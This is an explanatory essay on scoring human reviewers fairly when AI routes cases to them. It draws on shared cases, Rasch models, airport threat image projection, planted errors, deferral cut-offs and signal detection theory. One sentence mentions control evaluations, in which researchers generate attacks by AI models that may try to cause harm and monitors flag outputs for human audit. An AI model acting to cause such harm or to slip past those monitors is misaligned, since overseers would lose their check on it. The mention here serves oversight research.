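Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues call random referral to a human expert "impractical/unethical". This objection is strong if random routing would deprive a difficult case of human attention, but much weaker if every case that would have gone to a person still does and chance only adds more. The main drawbacks are then the reviewers' time and the work of finding reference answers for the extra cases. Every reviewer should get the same share of routine cases, or the added cases will themselves make caseloads unequal.

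### Giving several reviewers the same cases

Two people who judge the same cases face the same difficulty, whatever it is. An organisation can send a few per cent of its cases to several reviewers, who decide independently and don't know which cases are shared.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 150 | 20 |
| A wrong | 10 | 20 |

A is right on 170 of the 200 cases and B on 160, a difference of five percentage points. The difference comes entirely from the 30 cases on which only one of them is right. Using the same cases for both reviewers makes the comparison more precise. Its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance, is 2.7 points, compared with 3.8 if A and B had each judged a separate random set of 200 cases.

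Shared cases multiply the reviewers' work, because ten people judging 100 cases make 1,000 decisions. But the organisation needs only 100 reference answers to score all 1,000 decisions, which may save more effort than the repeated judging adds if each answer takes a panel of experts.

When shared cases have no reference answers, they can show that reviewers disagree but not who is right. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), two reviewers independently checked the same 60 AI-generated video ads for faults without seeing the AI checkers' findings. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.17 on whether scenes showed the product correctly and 0.14 on scene quality. It was close to zero, the level expected by chance, on the script and captions. The low agreement could mean that one reviewer was much better than the other, or that the instructions were too vague to apply consistently.

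### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Not everyone has to judge every shared case. If enough people overlap on some cases, item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, can estimate how able each reviewer is and how difficult each case is at the same time. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = θ − b

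Here p is the chance that the reviewer decides the case correctly, θ is the reviewer's ability and b is the case's difficulty. A reviewer whose ability equals the difficulty of a case has a 50% chance of getting it right. Because p depends only on the difference between θ and b, the analyst has to choose a zero point for the scale, usually by setting the average difficulty to 0.

In a simple example, reviewer A gets routine cases, reviewer B gets hard ones, and both also judge a shared set. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the cases within each set are equally difficult. The table gives each reviewer's odds of being right. Entries marked "predicted" are for cases that reviewer never saw.

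| | Routine cases | Shared cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 to 1 (89%) | 4 to 1 (80%) | 2 to 1 (67%), predicted |
| B | 4 to 1 (80%), predicted | 2 to 1 (67%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |

On the shared cases, A's odds are twice B's. If we set the difficulty of those cases to 0, A's ability is log 4, or 1.39, and B's is log 2, or 0.69. B's odds halve on the hard cases, so their difficulty is 0.69. Under the model, A would have odds of 2 to 1 on them. If each person's caseload was split evenly between the two kinds of case they saw, A's raw accuracy would be 84% and B's 58%, a gap of 26 points. On the shared cases the gap is 13 points, so about half the raw gap came from the caseloads.

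In practice, software estimates each case's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the decisions at once. This requires many judgments per case. Even with 20 judgments, an error rate of 12% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Comparisons between reviewers can also be unreliable when they share few cases. If A and B share only 30 cases and A gets 24 right, A's odds are 4 to 1, but one more right answer would make them 5 to 1 and raise all of A's predicted odds by a quarter.

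The model's main assumption is that the ratio between two reviewers' odds of judging a case correctly is the same for every kind of case. That fails if A is good at text and poor at video. If most of the hard cases were videos, A's predicted score on them would then be wrong. The shared cases should therefore be a random sample of the whole team's work, so that the analyst can check whether the ratio holds for each type of content. These cases can also expose bad reference answers. If the most able reviewers get a case wrong more often than the least able ones, someone should recheck the reference answer.

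*Optimizing Peer Grading* gives some evidence that shared material is worth the effort. One system it covers added calibration papers to gauge each grader and reduced the mean squared error of its grades by up to 39 points, even though it still assigned graders at random.

### Standard skill tests

In a standard test, people judge the same fixed set of cases outside their ordinary work, so routing can't affect the result. An organisation can give the test to applicants, to specialists who never share a queue, and to its own staff before and after it introduces AI.

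Facial recognition shows why such tests matter. The software proposes a match, and a person checks it before anyone acts on it. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on a study in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test, and their ability varied widely. The highest scorers tended to agree most with facial-recognition algorithms about which faces looked alike. David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado, who led the research, said the systems performed about as well as higher-scoring people. An average reviewer might therefore add little to a good system. Dobolyi argued that a person's skill at the task needs measuring just as an AI model's does.

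The study shows that a manager can learn very little from a job title about the kind of ability needed to catch false matches. It did not test employees checking real matches at work, so it doesn't show how many false matches a given reviewer would catch.

Airports have used skill tests for longer. The X-Ray Object Recognition Test has 256 X-ray images of bags, half of which contain a gun or a knife. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006) explain in *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT* that the weapons appear from the front or rotated, more or less covered by other objects, and in full or nearly empty bags. The ability to cope with these difficulties depends partly on the person, not on training, so the test can help an airport choose whom to hire. CASRA (2012), a security research centre with which Schwaninger is affiliated, reported that people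 with higher scores also detected more planted threats on the job.

A separate test measures how reviewers perform under good conditions, because they know they are being tested and may concentrate harder for an hour than they do in the seventh hour of a shift. Test cases hidden in ordinary work come closer to measuring their usual performance. A separate test also goes out of date as scams or slang change.

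### How airports plant threats

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so airports can't use real bombs to find out who would notice one. Many airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the machine reveals whether it had planted one. If the screener doesn't react to a planted image in time, a message tells them they missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, 2005).

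The score is the hit rate, the share of planted threats the screener detects. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), European Union rules require screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score to take extra training and pass a test before they go back to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on the score.

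The best evidence on what the hit rate measures comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first tested whether the score was consistent by repeatedly splitting each screener's results into two random halves and checking whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other. This gave them the score's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance. With about 100 planted threats per person, reliability was 0.7, which is enough for a first indication but not for a decision with consequences for an individual.

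Reliability fell over the four years because the threats became too easy to find. In the first six months, 93 planted threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the last six months it took 189. By then the average hit rate had passed 90%, and with nearly everyone close to the maximum, the score couldn't separate good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

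They then compared the hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item. Someone with the average pass rate of 79% would rise to about 85%. An earlier study had found a moderate correlation between the two measures in one set of data and none in another. This larger study is therefore reassuring, but it covers only one airport.

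Screeners detected more of the planted threats than of the items in the covert tests, so a 90% hit rate on planted threats doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons. The score is better for comparing people, or for following one person over time, than for estimating how safe the checkpoint is. Covert tests can also overstate performance. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) found that one of its covert testing programmes had probably produced pass rates above screeners' actual performance.

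The same report found that American airports had for years sent the TSA incomplete data on planted threats. After analysing several months of data in 2017, the agency concluded that planting threats helped keep screeners alert but did not provide the information it needed to design training. It chose to get that information from threat intelligence, covert tests and dedicated image-reading sessions.

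### Planting errors in other kinds of work

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a similar approach for people who check work with AI's help. They recommend taking cases that someone has already verified and inserting known errors into some of them. In AI-produced research, the error could be a wrong sign, an unsuitable statistical test, or data that leaked from a model's training set into its test set.

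The organisation leaves some of the verified cases clean, with no inserted error, so that it can count false alarms as well as misses. Otherwise, as Gan and Gan point out, a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to have perfect detection. Suppose two reviewers each get 100 cases with an inserted error and 100 clean ones. The first flags 95 of the errors and 60 of the clean cases, while the second flags 85 of the errors and 5 of the clean cases. The first has the higher hit rate but would hold up most of the good work they review.

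Airport scores usually lack this safeguard. The system Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke a rule on liquids or electronics, so they weren't false alarms. Some machines can show a complete pre-recorded bag instead of adding a threat to a real one, so they can also be used to plant harmless bags. That works only if the screener can't see the real luggage. Reviewers of posts, scans or computer code don't have a physical object in front of them, so planting complete cases should be easier.

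Gan and Gan also want organisations to test people with and without their usual AI checker. One reviewer might get 90% right with the checker and 60% without it, while a colleague gets 85% and 80%. The first reviewer does slightly better when the checker is working well, but much worse if it breaks down or is given work it can't handle. Scoring the checker alone on the same cases shows what it could contribute. If people using it do worse than they should, given their own ability and the checker's, they may be deferring to it too much, or they and the checker may be relying on the same evidence.

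The unaided test matters because skill can fade when a machine does most of the checking. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies, which are bowel examinations. In procedures done without AI, doctors found growths called adenomas 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain part of the fall. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for practice. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how a good score with AI help can hide a loss of unaided skill.

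One proposed remedy borrows from the rules for nuclear reactor operators. An American operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. For reviewers, the equivalent would be a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and supervision for anyone returning after too little practice. The tests should include the unfamiliar cases that people would face if the AI failed.

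### What can go wrong with planted cases

Reviewers may recognise planted cases. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 planted threats and judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, like a gun on top of a small purse. The problem was much more common for threats added to loose items in a tray (65%) than for those added to a bag (8%).

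Visible faults in the planted images seem to have had little effect on the overall score. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images. Threats poorly aligned with the objects around them were easier to find, while those that seemed to pass through objects were not measurably easier. Only about one image in six had the alignment fault, so removing it would have raised the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to just 12.8%. However, the study could test only the faults that the earlier raters had noticed, and planted text cases may be easier to recognize as planted, for instance if one person writes them all.

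Reviewers can also remember planted cases. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study used libraries of about 1,000 threat images and replaced at least 10% a year. Hit rates rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. An organisation can test for this by adding new planted cases regularly and comparing reviewers' performance on them with their performance on old ones of similar difficulty. If reviewers do well only on the old cases, they are probably recognising them.

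A reviewer may be good at finding planted errors and poor at finding natural ones. Gan and Gan stress that the results apply only to the kinds of error someone chose to insert, not to "errors no one thought to seed". Real mistakes from the organisation's own records are therefore better to plant than invented ones, especially mistakes that reviewers or the AI originally missed. Like the covert tests for screeners, a random check of reviewers' ordinary work is also useful for testing whether those who find the most planted errors miss the fewest natural ones.

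A blatant violation planted directly in a reviewer's queue will look odd if the AI normally removes such posts itself, a problem airports don't have. The organisation should run each candidate through the routing model and normally use only those the model would have sent to a person. It can make an exception for plants that imitate the AI's confident mistakes, which reviewers would otherwise see only among the random routine cases. Control evaluations, which test safeguards against AI models that may be trying to cause harm, already work in a similar way. Researchers generate attacks, and a monitoring model picks out suspicious outputs for people to audit. Gan and Gan suggest scoring the auditors on the attacks among those outputs.

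Planting also raises the prevalence of problems. If 1,000 posts contain five violations, adding 20 more raises the prevalence from 0.5% to about 2.5%. In a queue where half the posts already break the rules, the same 20 plants hardly change it. The effect is largest where problems are rare, which is also where plants are most useful. People tend to overlook rare targets, so reviewers may detect a larger share of violations in a queue with plants than they would without them. At airports, improving detection this way is part of the purpose of planting, and the airport in the study planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. But scores earned at different planting rates aren't comparable, so everyone in a comparison should get the same rate. The ordinary flag and detection rates should also exclude the plants.

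Finally, the organisation must ensure that planted errors never take effect. If a reviewer passes a planted bug, the system has to remove it before the software is released.

### Comparing people with the AI at the cut-off

The routing cut-off creates a natural experiment, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity design. If the AI settles cases scoring below 0.60 and sends the rest to people, a case scoring 0.59 is probably much like one scoring 0.61, but the AI decides the first and a person decides the second. Suppose the AI is right on 78% of the cases just below the cut-off and people are right on 84% of those just above it. People then add about six percentage points of accuracy on cases near the cut-off.

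Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, apply it to AI systems that defer some cases to people. They distinguish two scenarios, depending on whether the evaluator can see what the AI would have decided on the deferred cases.

In the first scenario, the evaluator can see how the AI would have decided the cases it deferred, as when a platform runs its model on every post. Both answers exist for each of these cases, so the evaluator can subtract the AI's accuracy from the people's without a natural experiment. The difference is larger than the gain in overall accuracy. If the AI defers 10% of cases and overall accuracy is two points higher than with the AI alone, people were 20 points more accurate than the AI on the deferred cases.

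In the second scenario only one answer exists for each case. An outside auditor may have no access to the AI's answers on deferred cases, or a hospital may have brought in AI to take over some of its doctors' work. The evaluator then fits a line to accuracy on each side of the cut-off, giving more weight to the nearest cases, and measures the gap where the lines meet it:

gain at the cut-off = people's accuracy just above − AI's accuracy just below

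This works only under a continuity assumption. If people had judged the cases on both sides, their average accuracy must not jump at the cut-off, and the same must hold for the AI. The assumption could fail if people make a special effort on a case because they know the AI has deferred it. Nobody can verify it directly, because each side lacks one of the two answers. But evaluators can look for signs of trouble, for example:

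- The number of cases may jump at the cut-off, which would suggest that someone has manipulated the scores.
- Traits that the decision can't affect, such as a patient's age, may differ sharply between the two sides.
- A gap may also appear at a made-up cut-off where the decision-maker doesn't change.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one artificial dataset and four real ones, simulating the deferral with answers that people had already given. In the first scenario, people were 1.9 points more accurate than the AI across all posts in a hate speech dataset, but 29.5 points more accurate on the 10% of posts that the system ranked highest for deferral. On an image-labelling dataset, people's advantage rose similarly, from 1.9 to 26.5 points. On chest X-rays it reached 20.9 points, though for female patients it was smaller and not statistically significant.

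Photographs of galaxies were the exception, as deferral brought no significant gain and people did worse than the AI when the system deferred larger shares of the images. The reference answer for each galaxy was the majority view of 30 people, and the "human expert" was one of those 30 picked at random. The result therefore shows only that the AI predicted the majority view better than a typical member of the group did.

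The second scenario gave much less certain results. On the artificial data, the gap at the cut-off ranged from 35.6 points in the AI's favour to 48.5 points in the people's favour, depending on where the cut-off was. Most estimates on the real data were not significant, partly because few cases lie close to a cut-off, but on the hate speech data one method gave a gain of 34.8 points for people at the cut-off that left them 10% of the posts.

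The galaxy data also failed some of the checks because so many scores bunched around one value that a tiny change in score could mean a large change in accuracy. The medical AI described earlier would be a poor candidate for the same reason, since it gave most cases one of two confidence scores.

A manager can use the gap to set the cut-off. If people are more accurate than the AI at the cut-off, sending them a few more cases should improve overall accuracy. If they are less accurate, sending them fewer should. A gap near zero suggests the cut-off is about right, provided both kinds of error matter equally.

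The gap has serious limits as a measure of a reviewer. It reflects the reviewer's gain over the AI rather than their skill, so if an update makes the AI four points more accurate near the cut-off, the gap falls by four points even though the reviewer hasn't changed. Palomba and colleagues also assume a single human expert. To compare several reviewers, an organisation would have to assign the cases near the cut-off to them at random, which would leave each reviewer with even fewer cases.

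Most importantly, the gap does not show how people and the AI compare on the hardest cases. In the mammogram example, a comparison at the cut-off of 0.20 would apply to women with scores close to 0.20, but not to the 6,723 women with scores above 0.50, for whom the radiologists might add much more than the machine, or much less. If different groups of cases have different cut-offs, the method can cover the range between the lowest and highest cut-offs, under further assumptions. Beyond that range, the organisation needs the AI's own answers on the deferred cases, as in the first scenario, or shared and planted cases that are as hard as the ones people receive.

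## Telling skill from strictness

Even when two reviewers get comparable cases, their results may differ because one is better at telling violations from harmless posts, or because both are equally good at this but one flags posts on less suspicion. A manager can change a reviewer's strictness with a new instruction, but fixing weak judgment takes training, better information or a second reader.

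### Two curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory separates skill from strictness. Researchers first used it to study the limits of the senses (see the primer in *Beyond detection rate*). In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy or unfairness. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use it to model checking tasks in job tests that let candidates work with an AI assistant.

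The theory assumes that every case raises some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, on a single scale, and that the reviewer flags whatever falls above their own threshold. Suspicion varies among both harmless cases and real problems. In the standard version, it follows a bell curve for each group, with the same width but a higher center for real problems. The curves overlap, so no threshold can separate the two groups perfectly.

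Skill is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d-prime"). Strictness is the position of the threshold, which the criterion, c, measures from the midpoint between the curves. Both come from two rates, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases flagged, or 1 − specificity):

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

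c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(77%) is 0.74 and z(23%) is −0.74. When c is 0, the share of problems a reviewer misses equals the share of harmless cases they wrongly flag. A reviewer with a negative c is stricter and needs less suspicion to flag a case.

Suppose reviewers A and B each judge 1,000 posts, of which 200 are violations.

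| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 154 (77%) | 178 (89%) |
| Violations missed | 46 | 22 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 184 (23%) | 320 (40%) |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| c | 0 | −0.5 |
| Raw accuracy | 77% | 66% |
| Cost, if a miss counts 10 and a false alarm 1 | 644 | 540 |

A and B are equally skilled, but B is stricter. B makes 112 more errors, so B looks much worse on raw accuracy. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, B's errors do less harm in total. The two would do equal harm if a miss were 5.7 times as bad. Raw accuracy counts both kinds of error the same, so someone who passed every post without looking would score 80%, higher than either A or B.

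The theory also gives the criterion with the lowest expected cost:

best c = ln[(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss] ÷ d′

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best c for A and B is ln(4 × 0.1) ÷ 1.5, or −0.61, so B is close to the best threshold and A is too lenient. If the errors were equally bad, the best c would be 0.92. A reviewer with that threshold would be right 85% of the time but would miss 57% of the violations. A bonus for raw accuracy pushes reviewers toward leniency whenever problems are rare.

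### The ROC curve

If A gradually lowered the threshold, both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate would rise. Plotting one against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from flagging nothing to flagging everything. A and B are at different points on the same curve. A more skilled reviewer has a higher curve, meaning higher sensitivity at any given false-alarm rate. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen violation looks more suspicious to the reviewer than a randomly chosen harmless post. For A and B, this is about 86%.

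A reviewer's ordinary decisions supply only one point on the curve. The formula for d′ infers the rest by assuming that the two bell curves have equal widths, so it can mislead when they don't. Suppose suspicion has a standard deviation of 1 for harmless posts and 1.5 for violations, and the averages are 2 apart. A reviewer who flags 16% of harmless posts would get a d′ of 1.67, while an equally skilled colleague who flags 50% would get 1.33. Small differences in d′ between reviewers of very different strictness are therefore weak evidence of a difference in skill.

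Asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision gives more points on the curve, but the confidence scores can be unevenly spread. In *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a study of bowel scans from 107 patients, they were so uneven that each reader's curve summarised only 15% to 47% of the patients. The area under the curve also led to very different conclusions from sensitivity and specificity. When judging reviewers, I would use the area to supplement those two rates, which describe decisions that affected someone.

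### Radiologists who diagnosed more and missed more

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (2022), Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) used ROC curves to find out why radiologists in US veterans' hospitals diagnosed pneumonia at such different rates. They started with the 5.5 million emergency-department X-rays mentioned earlier, taken between 1999 and 2015. Removing repeat X-rays, incomplete records and radiologists with very few cases left 4,663,840 X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

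They counted a miss when a patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next ten days. They could not observe false alarms directly, because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient had pneumonia once they have taken antibiotics. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the share diagnosed from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving them from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates to one at the 90th would raise the share of all patients sent home with undiagnosed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

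If the radiologists were equally skilled and saw similar patients, the ones who diagnosed pneumonia more often should have missed fewer cases. Each extra diagnosis either catches a case or is a false alarm, so 100 extra diagnoses should reduce misses by between 0 and 100. Instead, radiologists had 29 more misses for every 100 extra diagnoses. Differences in strictness alone cannot produce that pattern, because they only move radiologists along a shared ROC curve, so the ones who diagnosed more must, on average, have been on lower curves. Among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates also differed by 0.7 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

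Sicker patients could explain some radiologists' results, because assignment was close to random but not perfectly so across all 104 local units in the study. Chan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in the 44 units where patients' ages were evenly spread among radiologists, and found that misses rose by 34 per 100 extra diagnoses. They also tried all 1,024 combinations of ten sets of patient characteristics as controls, and the slope of misses against diagnoses never came close to zero.

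To measure skill and strictness separately, the researchers fitted a model in which each radiologist forms an imperfect impression of how likely the patient is to have pneumonia, and diagnoses it if that likelihood is above a threshold. Skill is the correlation between that impression and the patient's true condition. It averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist behaved as if a missed case were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis.

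In the model, giving everyone the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the same view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on misses. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions more than the upward slope does. "Skill" here may include effort and practice as well as eyesight and talent, since the more skilled radiologists were older, read more chest X-rays and spent longer on their reports. The treating physician also shared in the diagnosis, so a radiologist who explained findings clearly could appear more skilled.

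### Why a flag-rate target can do harm

A less skilled reviewer can be right to flag more cases. If a miss would do serious harm, a reviewer should pass a case only when fairly sure it is harmless, and someone with weaker judgment is less often sure. Gentzkow made this point about doctors in SIEPR's *Missed diagnoses*, arguing that it takes a very good doctor "to know when not to do things".

Suppose two reviewers each judge 10,000 cases, a fifth of which are problems, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. One has a d′ of 2.5 and the other 1.5, and each uses the best threshold for their own skill. A manager then notices the gap in their flag rates and tells both to flag 44% of cases, the average of their two rates.

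| | d′ 2.5, own threshold | d′ 2.5, 44% target | d′ 1.5, own threshold | d′ 1.5, 44% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34% | 44% | 54% | 44% |
| Problems missed | 106 | 46 | 174 | 282 |
| False alarms | 1,508 | 2,446 | 3,558 | 2,682 |
| Cost | 2,568 | 2,906 | 5,298 | 5,502 |

Before the manager sets the target, the less skilled reviewer flags more cases and also misses more problems, as the radiologists did. The target removes the difference in flag rates, but it doesn't improve either reviewer's judgment, and both get worse results. The skilled reviewer catches 60 more problems but raises 938 more false alarms. The other misses 108 more problems, and the total cost rises by about 7%.

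The harm is not always this large. Chan and colleagues simulated holding all the radiologists to the best possible single diagnosis rate, and the result was almost exactly as good as letting them choose for themselves. On a scale where 0 is the existing result and 1 is no errors, it scored −0.002 (standard error 0.015), with slightly fewer false alarms and slightly more misses. Even setting the ideal threshold for each person's skill gained only 0.004. Raising the least skilled quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile gained 0.059, and having two radiologists combine their impressions of each X-ray gained up to 0.348. In this setting, imposing a uniform rate would mostly have wasted effort that could have gone into improving skill.

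A fixed threshold helps when strictness is the problem. In the simulations, it did better than training only when society weighed the two errors very differently than the radiologists did. It might help, for example, with a moderation team that removes far too much because its managers once punished every miss.

The target could also be defended as equal treatment, but it mostly moves the unfairness from one group to another. In the example, the less skilled reviewer has a 44% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless post and the other has a 19% chance, which seems unfair to the post's author. The target narrows that gap to 34% against 31%, but it widens the gap in misses. The less skilled reviewer would miss 14% of problems instead of 9%, and the other would miss 2% instead of 5%. Whether people are protected from a harmful post would then depend more on which reviewer gets it.

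A fixed target for the flag rate is harder to defend when AI routes the cases, because the right rate depends on which cases the AI sends. In Bernstein and colleagues' mammograms, the cut-off of 0.20 alone raised the flag rate by more than half. A target set before the routing would therefore push radiologists to recall fewer women even though cancer had become more common in their caseload.

### When caseloads differ

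The test that exposed the radiologists' differences in skill depends on random assignment. As Microeconomic Insights notes, a radiologist with sicker patients could have both a higher diagnosis rate and a higher miss rate than an equally skilled colleague. Suppose reviewer A always flags 77% of violations and 23% of acceptable posts. If 10% of the caseload are violations, A flags 28% of posts, and missed violations make up 2.3% of the caseload. If 30% are violations, A flags 39%, and misses make up 6.9%. Someone who thought these records came from two different reviewers would conclude that the second was less skilled.

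If the organisation has reference answers for a fair sample of both flags and passes, it can calculate d′ instead, and this difference disappears. Sensitivity depends only on the violations and the false-alarm rate only on the harmless posts, so d′ stays at 1.5 when the numbers of each change. However, routing changes both the numbers and how the posts look, and a change in how they look does alter d′.

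The effect on d′ depends on whether the AI and the reviewer find the same cases easy. Suppose the AI clears 400 of A's 800 harmless posts and 20 of the 200 violations, and A still judges every post the same way.

| What the AI clears | A's sensitivity on the rest | A's false-alarm rate on the rest | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts unrelated to A's judgments | 77% | 23% | 1.48 |
| Mostly harmless posts that A would pass | 77% | 36% | 1.10 |
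| Violations that A would miss | 86% | 23% | 1.80 |
| Both of these | 86% | 36% | 1.42 |

In the second row, A would have passed 360 of the 400 harmless posts that the AI clears, so 144 of A's original 184 false alarms remain in a pile half the size. In the third row, all 20 violations that the AI clears are among A's 46 misses. A therefore looks less skilled when the AI agrees with A about harmless posts, and more skilled when they agree about violations.

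In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for an AI and a radiologist working together. When the AI rules cases out, the area under their joint ROC curve grows as their scores become more correlated on diseased cases and shrinks as they become more correlated on healthy ones. The reverse holds when the AI rules cases in, by recalling patients without a radiologist.

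The joint curve is also incomplete. Even a radiologist who flagged every mammogram above the 0.20 cut-off could not find the cancers the AI had cleared, so the curve would stop at a sensitivity of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. If the AI also recalls the most suspicious cases by itself, the curve starts above zero, because some false alarms happen whatever the radiologist does. Mastrianni and colleagues therefore measure only the area between these two limits. Comparing that partial area with the full area for a radiologist working alone would make the radiologist and AI together look much worse only because part of their curve is missing.

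The radiologists' own curve on the cases they receive still runs from flagging nothing to flagging everything, but it differs from the curve for all cases. The mammogram data show how much d′ and c can change when nobody's decisions do. These figures are calculated from the pooled counts, so they describe the group, not any one radiologist.

| Mammograms counted | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
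|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.9% | 8.1% | 2.35 | 0.22 |
| Scores above 0.20 | 89.7% | 11.9% | 2.45 | −0.04 |
| Scores above 0.50 | 95.6% | 16.5% | 2.68 | −0.37 |
| Scores from 0.05 to 0.50 | 73.7% | 8.6% | 2.00 | 0.37 |

The radiologists appear a little more skilled and considerably stricter with one cut-off, but less skilled and more lenient with two. A manager who used d′ from signal detection theory to try to control for strictness could still mistake the effect of routing for a change in ability.

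A d′ from routed cases still describes performance on those cases. If reviewers get random cases from the same routed queue, the organisation can compare their d′ values on that queue. The ranking may not hold across all cases, because one reviewer may be especially good at the kind the AI now clears. To compare reviewers across queues, or one reviewer before and after routing, the organisation needs cases of the same kind, such as the shared cases or random samples of routine work described earlier.

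### Who should set the threshold

The organisation should decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Errors harm users, patients and the public, and the trade-off they face shouldn't depend on who reviews their case. Reviewers often know things about the harm that managers don't, so they should have a say in the decision. But a reviewer who privately applies a different weighting changes the policy only for the people whose cases they review.

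The organisation can state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and let each reviewer apply that ratio, rather than dictating a flag rate. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should flag a case whenever the chance of a problem is above 1 ÷ (1 + k). If k is ten, that threshold is about 9%. The average radiologist in Chan and colleagues' study acted as if the threshold were 13%. Even when everyone follows this rule, less certain reviewers will rightly flag more cases.

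A fair score depends on what the organisation told people:

| Instruction to reviewers | Fair basis for a score |
|---|---|
| No guidance on the cost of errors | d′ on comparable cases |
| A stated cost ratio, with reviewers choosing their own threshold | Total cost of errors on comparable cases |
| A fixed rule for when to flag | d′, and whether the reviewer followed the rule |

No one can fairly rank A and B overall unless the organisation has told the reviewers how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. B is better if a miss is ten times as bad, and A is better if it is three times as bad. Without that guidance, marking either one down would punish them for guessing wrongly what the organisation wanted.

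Once the organisation has stated a ratio of ten, A's higher cost is a legitimate criticism. The organisation should still report d′ and c with the score, because they show that A needs to flag sooner rather than retrain. Reviewers also need regular feedback on their errors, because someone who overestimates their own skill will pass too many cases even if they accept the stated costs. Chan and colleagues point out that a threshold set wrongly for this reason does as much damage as one set by the wrong priorities.

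When the rule is fixed, the organisation is responsible for the consequences of the threshold. If its policy is to remove only blatant violations, it can blame reviewers for leaving up blatant ones, but not borderline ones.

Reviewers who see the AI's verdict before deciding also have a threshold for how readily they accept its advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models this threshold and finds that a neutral attitude is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate and can hurt when the person is more accurate. The comparison should use accuracy on the cases reviewers receive, so a reviewer told only the AI's accuracy on all cases could reasonably defer too much.

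The organisation also influences strictness through the software it provides. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two forms of AI assistance can produce equally good performance while leading people to demand different amounts of evidence. Designs that help people weigh a hypothesis kept their thresholds close to those of people working without AI. If a whole team's c shifts the week a new interface arrives, the organisation should check the interface before speaking to the reviewers.

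## How a caseload of hard cases changes the way people judge

The comparisons so far mostly hold a reviewer's decisions fixed and change only which ones are counted. But reviewers notice how common problems are in their queue, how often the AI is right and how long they have been working, and this may change how they judge. A reviewer's score can therefore partly reflect working conditions, even after a perfect adjustment for difficulty.

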